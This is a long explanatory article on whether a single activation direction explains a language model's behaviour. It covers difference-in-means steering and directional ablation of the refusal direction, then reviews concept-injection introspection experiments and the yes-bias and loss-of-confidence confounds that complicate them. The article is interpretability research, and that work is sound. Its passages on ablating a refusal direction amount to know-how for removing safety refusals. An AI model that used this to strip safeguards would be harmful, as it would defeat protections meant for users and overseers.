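# Linear confounds in interpretability: how to test whether a single direction explains a model's behaviour

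## What does it mean to say that one direction explains a behaviour?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A language model computes with thousands of numbers at once, but researchers often find that a single direction in the space of those numbers seems to account for much of a behaviour, such as refusing a request. This may be the explanation they wanted. If they believe a richer mechanism is at work, however, the direction is a rival explanation, called a linear confound. For example, a direction that simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes" could produce results that look like evidence of a more sophisticated mechanism. To decide between the two explanations, researchers need to state the one-direction explanation exactly.

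### Activations, directions and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. At every layer and token position it holds an activation, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Each layer reads the vector at a position and, through the attention mechanism, those at earlier positions, then computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

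A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the number you get by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. In two dimensions, for example, if the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of h that lies along d is therefore 2d = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d. Every activation splits in this way. In Gemma 2-2B, the projection is still one number, while the remainder can vary in 2,303 dimensions.

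The most common way to find a direction is to compare two sets of inputs. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (4, 5) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0). Their difference, (3, 4), is the difference-in-means vector, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto this direction are 6.4 and 3.6 for the harmful requests and −0.2 and 0.2 for the harmless ones, so the projection alone separates the two sets. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes this method and its main alternative, which is to train a probe (a small linear classifier) to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the vector.

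Either vector can then serve as a steering vector, which the experimenter multiplies by a strength α and adds to the activation while the model generates text. With α = 0.5, adding (3, 4) to h = (2, 1) gives (3.5, 3) and raises the projection from 2 to 4.5. Directional ablation instead subtracts the part of the activation along d, which changes h to (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the projection to zero.

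### The account and its predictions

In symbols, the one-direction account of a behaviour is

P(behaviour | v) = f(w·v)

where v is a vector at a stated layer and position, w is a fixed direction, and f is a function that turns one number into a probability. The vector v may be the whole activation or something the experimenter adds to it. In the second case the later layers receive h + v, whose projection is w·h + w·v. For a fixed prompt the first term is a constant, which f can absorb.

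When most people speak of a direction "for" something, they mean that f is monotone, so it never falls as the projection grows. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, in this form. A looser version lets f have any shape, so the behaviour might appear only at middling projections, or at any projection far enough from zero on either side. No real f stays monotone at every strength, because strong enough steering ruins the model's output. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced concept injection, which involves adding a concept's steering vector to a model and asking whether it notices an injected thought. The paper reports that at high strengths the model's answers become incoherent and neither affirm nor deny anything. A claim that f is monotone therefore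 needs to specify the range of strengths it covers.

Within that range it makes four predictions.

- Vectors with equal projections onto w produce the behaviour equally often, however much they differ otherwise.
- The remainder is irrelevant. Exchanging one vector's remainder for another's changes nothing.
- Removing the projection onto w removes the effect. If v was an added vector, the behaviour returns to its rate without the addition. If v was the whole activation, every input ends up at the same rate, f(0), which need not be the rate on ordinary inputs, because their projections need not average zero.
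- If the behaviour is absent at zero, v and −v cannot both trigger it. One of the two has a projection of zero or less, and there a monotone f can be no higher than f(0).

Only the prediction about opposite vectors depends on f being monotone. A symmetric f, such as one that rises with the square of the projection, can violate it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this prediction to pairs of concepts. If one direction governs whether a model detects an injection, then at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A can trigger detection.

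An experiment usually tests one particular w, such as the difference-in-means direction, so a failed prediction refutes the account only for that w. A defender can reply that some other w would have passed. If f may also have any shape, this reply is hard to answer from observation alone, because a randomly tilted w gives every vector in a finite sample a slightly different projection, and a sufficiently jagged f can then fit all the data. The account becomes testable again if f has to be monotone, or at least smooth, or if the experimenter deliberately builds vectors with equal projections. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the popular claim that *some* features are directions. No counterexample can refute that claim, because a defender can always say that the feature in question was not one of the "some".

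Another difficulty is that w and v are different kinds of object. The vector v is a displacement, which describes how the activation moves, while w is a readout, which describes what the later layers take from the activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a computer stores both as lists of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. For example, w = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (3, 4) are parallel, and their dot product is 5. If the second axis is measured in units half as large, v becomes (3, 8), and w must become (0.6, 0.4) to give the same answers. The dot product is still 5, but the vectors are no longer parallel. Whether a displacement is parallel to the readout therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, so using a difference in means, which is a displacement, as a candidate for w requires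 an extra assumption.

The best-known paper in the area, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), makes this assumption. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal of harmful requests in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. As Yao and colleagues observe, Arditi and colleagues used one difference-in-means array in both roles. They added it at full length as a displacement, and they normalised it and projected it out. Both operations are legitimate, but the evidence for "a single refusal direction" supports two separate claims that use the same array.

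### Why several directions may amount to one

A researcher who finds that three directions contribute to a behaviour may feel that the one-direction account is finished. It is not, if the contributions add. Suppose the behaviour depends on a weighted sum of projections onto d1, d2 and d3. Then

a1(d1·v) + a2(d2·v) + a3(d3·v) = (a1d1 + a2d2 + a3d3)·v

and the right-hand side is one projection, up to scale, onto one combined vector. With the three coordinate axes as directions and weights 2, 1 and 2, the combined vector is (2, 1, 2). An experimenter who pushes along each axis in turn sees an effect every time, and removing the first axis leaves the others working, which looks very much like three mechanisms. Yet (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both score 3 and behave identically, and a push along (1, 0, −1) does nothing at all. The model may well compute the three terms with separate components. The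 account concerns only what the behaviour depends on, and here that is one number.

The single-direction account fails only if a nonlinearity acts on the separate projections before they are added. A nonlinearity applied after the sum is part of f. For example, suppose a score adds the positive parts of two coordinates x and y and ignores the negative parts. If the score depended only on the projection onto a direction w, it would be constant along the line through zero perpendicular to w. Since the score is zero at zero, it would be zero along that whole line. But every line through zero contains a point where x or y is positive, and the score is positive there, so no w works. The opposite vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also both score 1.

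The other solution is to measure several outputs that vary separately. If one behaviour depends on x and another on y, no single projection determines both, even though one direction fully explains each. The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as the behaviour. Macar and colleagues score *detection* (whether the model reports an injected thought) separately from *identification* (whether it names the right concept). Evidence that identification depends on many directions does not show whether detection depends on only one.

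Days of the week are the standard natural example of a feature that needs more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples that include studies finding that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. Projecting such a circle onto the axis through Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, about 0.62 of the radius. Tilting the axis separates them again but interleaves days from the two halves of the week. The circle is an objection to one-dimensional representation, but Yao and colleagues stress that it is not an objection to linear representation in general, since it lies in a plane and a plane is a linear object.

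### Why the claim must name a place

A behaviour may depend on a single projection of the activations at layer 30 but on a much more complicated function of them at layer 10. Lee and colleagues conclude that a linear claim is well defined only for a given model, location, feature and set of inputs. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Location matters too. The theorems that explain why training should favour linear structure apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. The theorems therefore can't be used to support a direction found at a middle layer, and the survey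 treats this mismatch as an open problem.

Where the direction is added or removed also matters. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports that adding the refusal direction at a single token is enough to produce refusal, but removing it at that token suppresses refusal only weakly. Strong suppression comes from removing it at every layer and position. Saying that this direction explains refusal is therefore a claim about many layers and positions at once.

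At the model's final activation, a single direction explains almost any behaviour. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains, the logit of a token is, up to scale, the projection of the final activation onto that token's column of the unembedding matrix. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" is therefore the projection onto the difference of two columns, and it determines the odds between the two answers. The final normalisation complicates this because it rescales the activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself, but this affects the size of the logit difference more than the direction it comes from. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examined this last stage across 90 tasks and 14 models. It found that when every input contrasts the same two answers and the model does not cap its logits, the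 output responds to almost exactly the same directions for all inputs.

Just before the output, a single direction governs the choice between two tokens because of matrix multiplication. The same is partly true slightly further back. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied why Gemma 2-2B-it wraps its JSON output in code-block markers. They subtracted the unembedding vector for the code-block marker from the one for an opening brace, and added the result in the last six of the model's 26 layers. At sufficient strength, this removed the wrapping on every query, and the same direction also distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output. They present this as the case in which detecting and controlling a behaviour coincide, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees that when the direction is built from two output tokens and added so near the end.

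Even here, where w is all but known, a difference in means does not recover it. In the two-answer tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° between the direction the output reads and the average change in the activation from one kind of input to the other. Most of what differs between the inputs is invisible to the choice. (They also show that a learned swap at this point can move the answer further than swapping the entire activation.)

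At every layer, the one-direction account is trivially correct for a single prompt and a small enough push v, whatever the mechanism. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small change, so the logit difference changes by roughly g·v, where g is the gradient, the list of its sensitivities to each number in the activation. Choosing w along g therefore makes the account correct. The account is informative about the model only if the same w works across prompts, at strengths that change the behaviour.

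### What direction-finding methods return

Some methods return a single direction whatever the data look like, so their output is no evidence that the behaviour has one. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it, always yields one vector. Suppose the behaviour occurs at the activations (2, 0.1) and (−2, 0.1) and is absent at (0, 0). The behaviour depends on distance from zero along the first axis, whether positive or negative. The two large values cancel, so the difference in means is (0, 0.1). After normalisation, the "direction of the behaviour" is the second axis, along which the activations span only 0.1, compared with 4 along the first. A linear probe with one output likewise returns one weight vector, and principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, always has a first component.

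The spread of individual activation differences around their average is some evidence of whether a single direction represents a behaviour well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared the activation difference for each training pair with the averaged vector, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way than when they scattered and the average summarised them poorly. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of the model's representation.

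Averaging also picks up everything that differs between the two sets, including unwanted differences. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that when the models succeeded on contradictory pairs, they had nearly always given the label "contradiction", and when they failed, they nearly always had not. So a vector built from successes and failures would inevitably pick up a preference for a label. Using a principal component did no better.

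Even a clean direction that separates the two sets perfectly may play no part in the behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, where a linear readout can recover the property, from its *use*, where later computation depends on it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a model with 160 million parameters that, at one stage of training, did worse than chance at a forced choice between names. A direction in its activations recorded whether a name had already appeared. If that direction had caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 at four times the strength. Galeone and colleagues met the same problem with invented places and people. A linear probe on Gemma's activations separated real entities from fictitious ones without error, but adding the difference-in-means vector for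 that distinction made the model refuse less and fabricate more.

### Adding and removing

A direction can be readable from a model's activations without affecting its behaviour, so researchers test it by intervening. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) describe the usual standard in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Adding the direction, which changes h to h + αd, should induce the behaviour on inputs that do not normally elicit it. Ablating the direction, which changes h to h − (d·h)d, should suppress the behaviour on inputs that normally do. They count a trial as a success only if the text stays coherent, which is sensible because a model that produces only incoherent text also doesn't refuse. Addition is usually taken to test whether the direction is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablation whether it is necessary. Safety refusal passes both tests by the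 measure Arditi and colleagues used.

Many directions fail this demanding test, but passing it does not establish that a single direction explains the behaviour, because the test does not check whether other directions also matter. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when two coordinates, x and y, both exceed 1. Setting x to zero always removes the behaviour, and adding enough to x produces it in every prompt where y is already high. If all the experimenter's prompts happen to have a high y, the x direction passes both halves of the test. The y direction is just as responsible, and would also pass on prompts with a high x.

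The same gap appears in real models, though less cleanly. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* tested directions that earlier work had said make a model decline questions about things it does not know. The published steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation, far outside anything that ordinary inputs produce. Swapping in values of the same feature taken from natural inputs reproduced little of the behaviour. The paper also tested denser directions. Installing one in a Llama model was nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it at the relevant token hardly reduced the behaviour. In a Gemma model, the asymmetry was reversed.

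Two edits can produce similar behaviour while changing the activation in different ways. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used a task in which the model has to track a changing state, and found a 16-dimensional part of the activation, a register, that holds this state. A steering vector produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples, compared with 80% agreement from editing the register directly. But the vector was more than twice as long as the matching register edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay within the register, so it achieved similar results largely by changing other parts of the activation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more generally that steering is evidence of causal influence but should not by itself be treated as a mechanistic explanation.

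People often cite another finding alongside these, but it concerns the steering vector v rather than w. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that a working steering vector is not unique. In two models and for five traits such as politeness and truthfulness, adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector changed the measured trait by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which the paper classes as negligible. Vectors from two different extraction methods, with cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, also had similar effects. The paper concludes that steering is limited in what it can reveal about a model's internals, which is right as a point about v. However, the one-direction account predicts the same result. If only w·v matters, then with w = (0.6, 0.8) the perpendicular vectors (5, 0) and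 (0, 3.75) both have projection 3 and must have the same effect, and a random vector of length one in thousands of dimensions will have a projection onto w close to zero. Many interchangeable steering vectors are therefore compatible with a single readout direction, whereas two vectors with the same projection onto w and reliably different effects would be incompatible with it.

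## Does the direction merely push the model towards one answer?

A steering vector that lies partly along a "yes" direction makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to every question, including the one being tested. Most of the debate about this confound concerns concept injection, where the evidence is that the model answers "yes" to a question about injected thoughts.

### How concept injection works

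In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested a range of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at the token just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. Some demonstrations used a pair of contrasting prompts instead. For example, Lindsey subtracted a control prompt's activation from that of a prompt in capital letters to get an "all caps" vector, and Claude Opus 4.1 described the resulting thought as something to do with loudness or shouting.

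In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the concept vector at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the reply. The control trials had no injection.

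A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards bread will eventually write about bread, and could then infer from its own text that something had happened to it. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on roughly 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, gave so many false positives that none of them scored above zero overall.

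Lindsey also injected random vectors and concept vectors with their signs reversed. The random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model detected something on only 9 of 100 trials. The reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although the words the model named followed no visible pattern. Lindsey acknowledges that the mechanism behind the results could be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized".

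### What answer rates can hide

Lindsey considered whether the vectors might turn "no" into "yes" in general, either by biasing the model towards affirmative answers or by making it less confident. As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of affirmative answers did not rise.

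The factual question is a weaker control than it looks, because the model is so sure of the answer. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on every question, and the model starts with a mild "no" on the detection question and a very strong "no" on the factual one. The injection could then change only the detection answer to "yes", even though it pushes both answers equally.

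| Question | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | +1 | 4.7% | 73% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −10 | −6 | 0.005% | 0.25% |

The vector pushes the model equally towards "yes" on both questions. But in 100 trials the experimenter would see about 73 "yes" answers to the detection question and probably none to the factual one, and could easily conclude that the vector affects only the detection question.

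*Introspection or confusion?*, a LessWrong post, describes this happening in Mistral 22B. Its author injected an "all caps" vector and asked the model either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. As the strength increased, the logit difference rose in the same way on both questions. At a medium strength, the model answered "yes" about the thought and "no" about the sum. This is the pattern Lindsey's control was meant to detect, but here it came from a shift common to both questions.

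Lindsey reported only answer rates for the control questions, so we can't tell from the published result whether Claude's logits moved. When Lindsey used a different prompt, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. The model may have noticed that something was wrong without being able to say what, or injection may make "yes" more common on any question to which the model does not already have a firm answer. Control questions with firm answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

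### Comparing the shifts themselves

With an open model, researchers can read the logits and compare the shifts directly. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, added a concept vector at that sentence's tokens, and asked the model to answer YES or NO to whether it detected an injection. Then they repeated the injection but asked a factual question instead.

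The detection question and the factual questions shifted by almost the same amount. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the detection question shifted by 0.01 logits less on average. At the earliest layer and the highest strength, detection rose by 3.19 logits and the factual questions by 3.22. If Hahami and colleagues had only checked whether the logit difference rose above its baseline, they would have credited the model with 97.3% accuracy at this setting.

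The paper describes the confound as a bias towards affirmative answers, but its figures only partly fit that description. The baseline on the detection question was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 brought it to −0.77, and the model still leaned towards NO on average. Averaged over strengths, injection pushed the model towards YES at only the two earliest of the eight layers tested. From layer 8 onwards, it pushed the model slightly towards NO, again by the same amount on both questions. The result is strong evidence that this model's answer carries no information about the injection beyond a general shift. It is weaker evidence about why Claude says "yes", and Hahami and colleagues leave open the possibility that detection appears only in larger models.

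*Introspection or entropy?*, a later LessWrong post, covers 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. It defines an introspection score as

(detection with injection − detection without) − (factual with injection − factual without)

where each term is a logit difference between "yes" and "no". A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The mean was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.16, which looks like a firm null result. But individual models had large scores of both signs: +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, +3.27 for a Llama with 3 billion, −2.79 for an OLMo with 7 billion and −2.83 for a Qwen with 32 billion.

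The scores are so far apart that an interval treating the 14 models as a sample of open models would extend at least 1 logit either side of the mean. The published interval is much narrower, so it is presumably based on individual injections as the units, and it is of little use for predicting how another model would behave. An average of zero also doesn't mean that each model is near zero. The post's author accepts this in part and calls the reading "mixed, but largely deflationary".

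### A push or a loss of confidence?

A uniform push towards "yes" cannot explain the large scores of both signs, because it would cancel out of the score. The post suggests that injection shrinks the logit difference towards zero, making the model less certain of whatever it would have said. When the author plotted each question's average shift against its baseline, the questions that began with the strongest "no" moved furthest towards "yes". *Introspection or confusion?* had already proposed a version of this account, in which a random disturbance tends to bring the logit difference back to around zero and sometimes pushes it past zero.

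*Introspection or entropy?* tests this idea by reversing the questions. "Is the Earth flat?" becomes "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question becomes "Was this a control trial?" A push towards "yes" should strengthen a correct "yes" about the Earth's shape, whereas a loss of confidence should weaken it. In several models, including Gemma-27B and Qwen-8B, answers to the factual questions moved towards "no".

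The results differ between models, however. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both the reversed detection question and the factual questions. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the reversed question and "yes" on the factual ones, which is the pattern expected from genuine detection. Qwen-14B moved the opposite way on both. The author finds that grouping questions by their baselines removes most of the irregularity, but concedes that the evidence is behavioural and that the mechanism is unknown.

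If the account is right, the introspection score is flawed, because subtracting the factual shift removes a uniform push but not shrinkage. Suppose the logit difference starts at −10 for the detection question and −5 for the factual question, and injection shrinks both by 40%. They move to −6 and −3, shifts of 4 and 2 logits, so the score is +2 although the model has detected nothing. If the baselines were swapped, the score would be −2. Some of the large scores may have arisen this way. A fair control question would need to start from the same logit difference as the detection question.

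The two accounts also differ in whether they involve a single direction. Lindsey's recipe subtracts an average over other randomly chosen words, so across many concepts the vectors' projections onto any fixed direction should average roughly zero. With a "yes" direction at the injection layer, the vectors for some concepts would therefore push the model towards "yes" and others towards "no". A loss of confidence could instead depend on the size of the disturbance regardless of its direction, and then no single w at the injection layer would describe it. The accounts look alike at the final activation, because any change in the odds of "yes" against "no" is a change in one projection there.

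### Stopping the injection before the answer

Lindsey's experiments and *Introspection or entropy?* both keep adding the steering vector while the model answers. In the comments under the post, a researcher who writes as vgel objected that this adds a lot of noise to the answer, and that a model may name the concept simply because the active vector makes the word likely.

vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, had avoided the problem by steering only the first part of the conversation. As a transformer reads a text, it stores keys and values, which are vectors that later tokens consult through attention. vgel injected the concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first message and a fixed reply, removed the steering vector, and only then asked about an injected thought. Whatever the later tokens learn about the injection, they have to get from the store.

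Injecting "cat" initially raised the chance of "yes" from 0.150% to only 0.522%. After vgel added a document explaining how transformers could in principle introspect, the same injection raised it from 0.757% to 53.1%. On factual questions asked after the same document, the chance of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005% on average, which vgel treats as no significant shift.

The worked example shows why the factual percentages need converting to logits. In logits, the factual questions rose from about −11.5 to −9.9, a shift of 1.6, so injection did affect them. But the detection question rose from −4.9 to +0.1, a shift of 5.0. The factual figures are rounded averages, but rounding could not account for a gap this large. A uniform push would have shifted both by the same amount. If injection had shrunk every logit by the same proportion, the factual questions would have moved further, because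 they started further from zero. Neither account explains the result for "cat" in this set-up.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, extended the experiment to nine concepts and 24 versions of the prompt. Without the explanatory document, injection moved the chance of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, and with it from 0.8% to 39.9%. They also widened the range of control questions:

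- Questions with a firm "yes" or a firm "no" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.
- Questions with no agreed answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8.0 points.
- Questions on which people and models are often mistaken, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points.

The pizza question, which starts at even odds, is a better check for a uniform push than any number of firm facts. The detection question went from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits, and the same shift would take the pizza question from 50% to nearly 99%. It moved nowhere near that much. However, the pizza question can't test for a loss of confidence, because the model has no confident answer to begin with. The questions that people often get wrong are more troubling, because in several versions of the prompt they moved more than the detection question did.

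If lost confidence only shrinks the logit difference towards zero, a model that would otherwise say "no" has at most a 50% chance of saying "yes" on injection trials. Its average accuracy over injection and control trials can then be at most 75%, even with no false positives. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the standard question and the explanatory document, so shrinkage alone cannot explain its result. Llama-3.3-70B reached 75.2% without the document, almost exactly at this limit. With the document, its false positive rate rose to 97% and its accuracy fell to 37.9%, which together imply that injection lowered the rate of "yes" from 97% to about 73%. Lost confidence would lower the rate in this way, whereas detection would raise it.

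Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was asked whether some concept "seems particularly salient", its accuracy was 68–84% whichever document the prompt included, and also with no document. But as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, a model could answer that question from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing, without detecting that anyone had injected it. They also falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights towards the concept. It did about as well as when they described the injection correctly, so it apparently cannot tell which kind of intervention took place.

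Stopping the steering before the question does not by itself remove the confound. Hahami and colleagues also added the vector only at the tokens of one earlier sentence, and they still found equal shifts on detection and factual questions. The comparison with control questions is still necessary, and its outcome seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

### Choosing among alternatives

Another solution is to replace the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. Suppose the model has to say which of three sentences contains the injected thought, and its logits for "1", "2" and "3" are 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Adding 4 to all three leaves "2" ahead, and so does shrinking the gaps between them. A vector that favoured the token "2" would be right only when the thought was injected into the second sentence. If the experimenter injects the thought into each sentence equally often, the model's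 accuracy would then be one in three, which is chance.

*Introspection via localization* (2025) tried a different protocol, citing the difficulty of separating introspection from steering noise. Hahami and colleagues ran a localization test with ten sentences on the same Llama model that had failed the yes-or-no test. In each trial they injected the vector into every sentence in turn, so that sentence wording and order could not favour the right answer. The model chose the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. The model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

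Both abilities depend on injecting early. The 88% accuracy came from injecting at layer 2 of 32, and accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8. Hahami and colleagues found that, in every trial with an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention from the final token to the correct sentence more than to any other sentence. The final answer then formed gradually over later layers. Lindsey's best layer was much later, two thirds of the way through the model, so the two experiments may not be measuring the same ability.

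These results rule out a uniform push on the output, but they are compatible with a single direction at the injected tokens. That direction could measure how odd a token's activation is. Injection would raise the projection onto it at one sentence, attention would carry the ten projections forward, and the model would pick the largest. Doubling the strength doubles the change in the projection, so the same direction would also let the model compare strengths. This explanation requires nearly all of the ten concept vectors to point the same way along the direction, since an average of 88% means that few can fail. Macar and colleagues' test with opposite vectors addresses that requirement.

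It is also unclear whether the model recognises an injection or just picks the sentence that stands out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asked models to choose between thought injection, prompt manipulation and a control trial. In one condition, models given a real injection chose "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6%. So they noticed something, but could hardly tell a change to their activations from a change to the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise the paper as evidence for a general anomaly detector, and say they have not tested whether their own models could make this distinction.

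Another option is to ask the model which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled the list between trials, and removed the steering before reading the answer as a digit. A tendency to write the word "cat" does not help the model choose the number beside it. They measured success as mutual information, the number of bits by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is 3.17 bits. The standard question with the explanatory document gave 1.05 bits, and the best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66.

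The figures for individual concepts show why the measure has to correct for a bias towards certain answers. With the standard question and the document, the readout was right on 99.7% of "programming" trials, but it also favoured "programming" on 43% of all trials. It was right on only 38.9% of "love" trials, but this was eight times the rate at which it favoured "love" overall, so it is better evidence that the concept affected the readout. It was almost never right on "cats" or "bread". Averaged over the nine concepts, accuracy was about 30%, against 11% by chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took these readings from layer 62 of 64, where the signal was strongest before weakening towards the output.

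Neither a uniform "yes" direction nor a general loss of confidence can produce this result. It shows that information about the concept persists in the model and can affect a choice, but not that the same information produces the "yes" on the detection question. Detection and identification were positively correlated across prompts in the 32-billion-parameter model (0.68), but not significantly in either of the larger models. Identification was best under a prompt where detection was at chance.

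### Causal bypassing

Hahami and colleagues left concept naming out of their detection test because of causal bypassing, a problem they credit to Morris and Plunkett. An experimenter can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too, but the intervention may change the report by some other route. For example, injecting the "bread" vector creates a state that represents bread, but it also makes the word "bread" more likely. If the model then writes "the thought is about bread", it may have read its own state, or it may have written "bread" only because the injection made that word more likely.

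Detection seems safer. An "all caps" vector has nothing to do with receiving an injection, so it is hard to see why it would make a model claim one unless the model had noticed. The vector might push the model towards "yes", which is why the factual control questions matter. But those questions would not catch a subtler bypass. A "bread" vector may make the model more inclined to mention bread, and saying "yes, I detect a thought" gives it a chance to do so. Saying that the Earth is flat does not, so the answers to the control questions would stay the same even if the model had noticed nothing.

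Lindsey tested this by changing the prompt to invite the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it did *not* detect a thought. Either answer then gave the model a chance to mention bread. Claude Opus 4.1 still reported detecting a thought in 9 of 50 trials (18%). This makes the bypass less likely, but with only 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%, so a moderate contribution from the bypass could have gone unnoticed.

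*Introspection or entropy?* tested more directly whether the shift depends on content, by asking about a named concept. The model was asked, for instance, whether it detected a thought about oceans, and the injected vector was either the one for "oceans" or one for a very different concept, such as "masquerades". The matching vector did not produce a significantly larger shift towards "yes" in any of the 14 models. The post treats this as evidence against introspection, but it is mainly evidence against the ability to read the *content* of a thought. A model that could tell only that something was unusual would also respond equally to both vectors, as would a model with a general push towards "yes".

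Lindsey's experiment on unintended outputs made a similar comparison and did find a difference. Lindsey put an unlikely word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said that it was an accident. Injecting the "bread" vector into the activations before the word made Claude more likely to accept it as intended. Lindsey compared this with either no injection or the vector for a random concept, whichever led to fewer apologies, so a general push towards saying "I meant it" would not have counted. Content-specific effects rule out such a push, but they do not establish that the model is reporting on itself. The injection may have made "bread" look like a sensible reply to what came before, with no memory of an intention involved.

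### Letters instead of meanings

A steering vector may do well on any multiple-choice test, not only one about introspection, by pushing the model towards a particular answer token. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping a steering vector fixed while changing what the answer letters meant. Their main data set, NormBank, contains social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built difference-in-means vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters. A vector built to favour "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it controls the judgement, but should still favour C if it controls the answer token.

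The results below are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each figure is how much the vector raises the target answer's log-likelihood relative to the answer it steers away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
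| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
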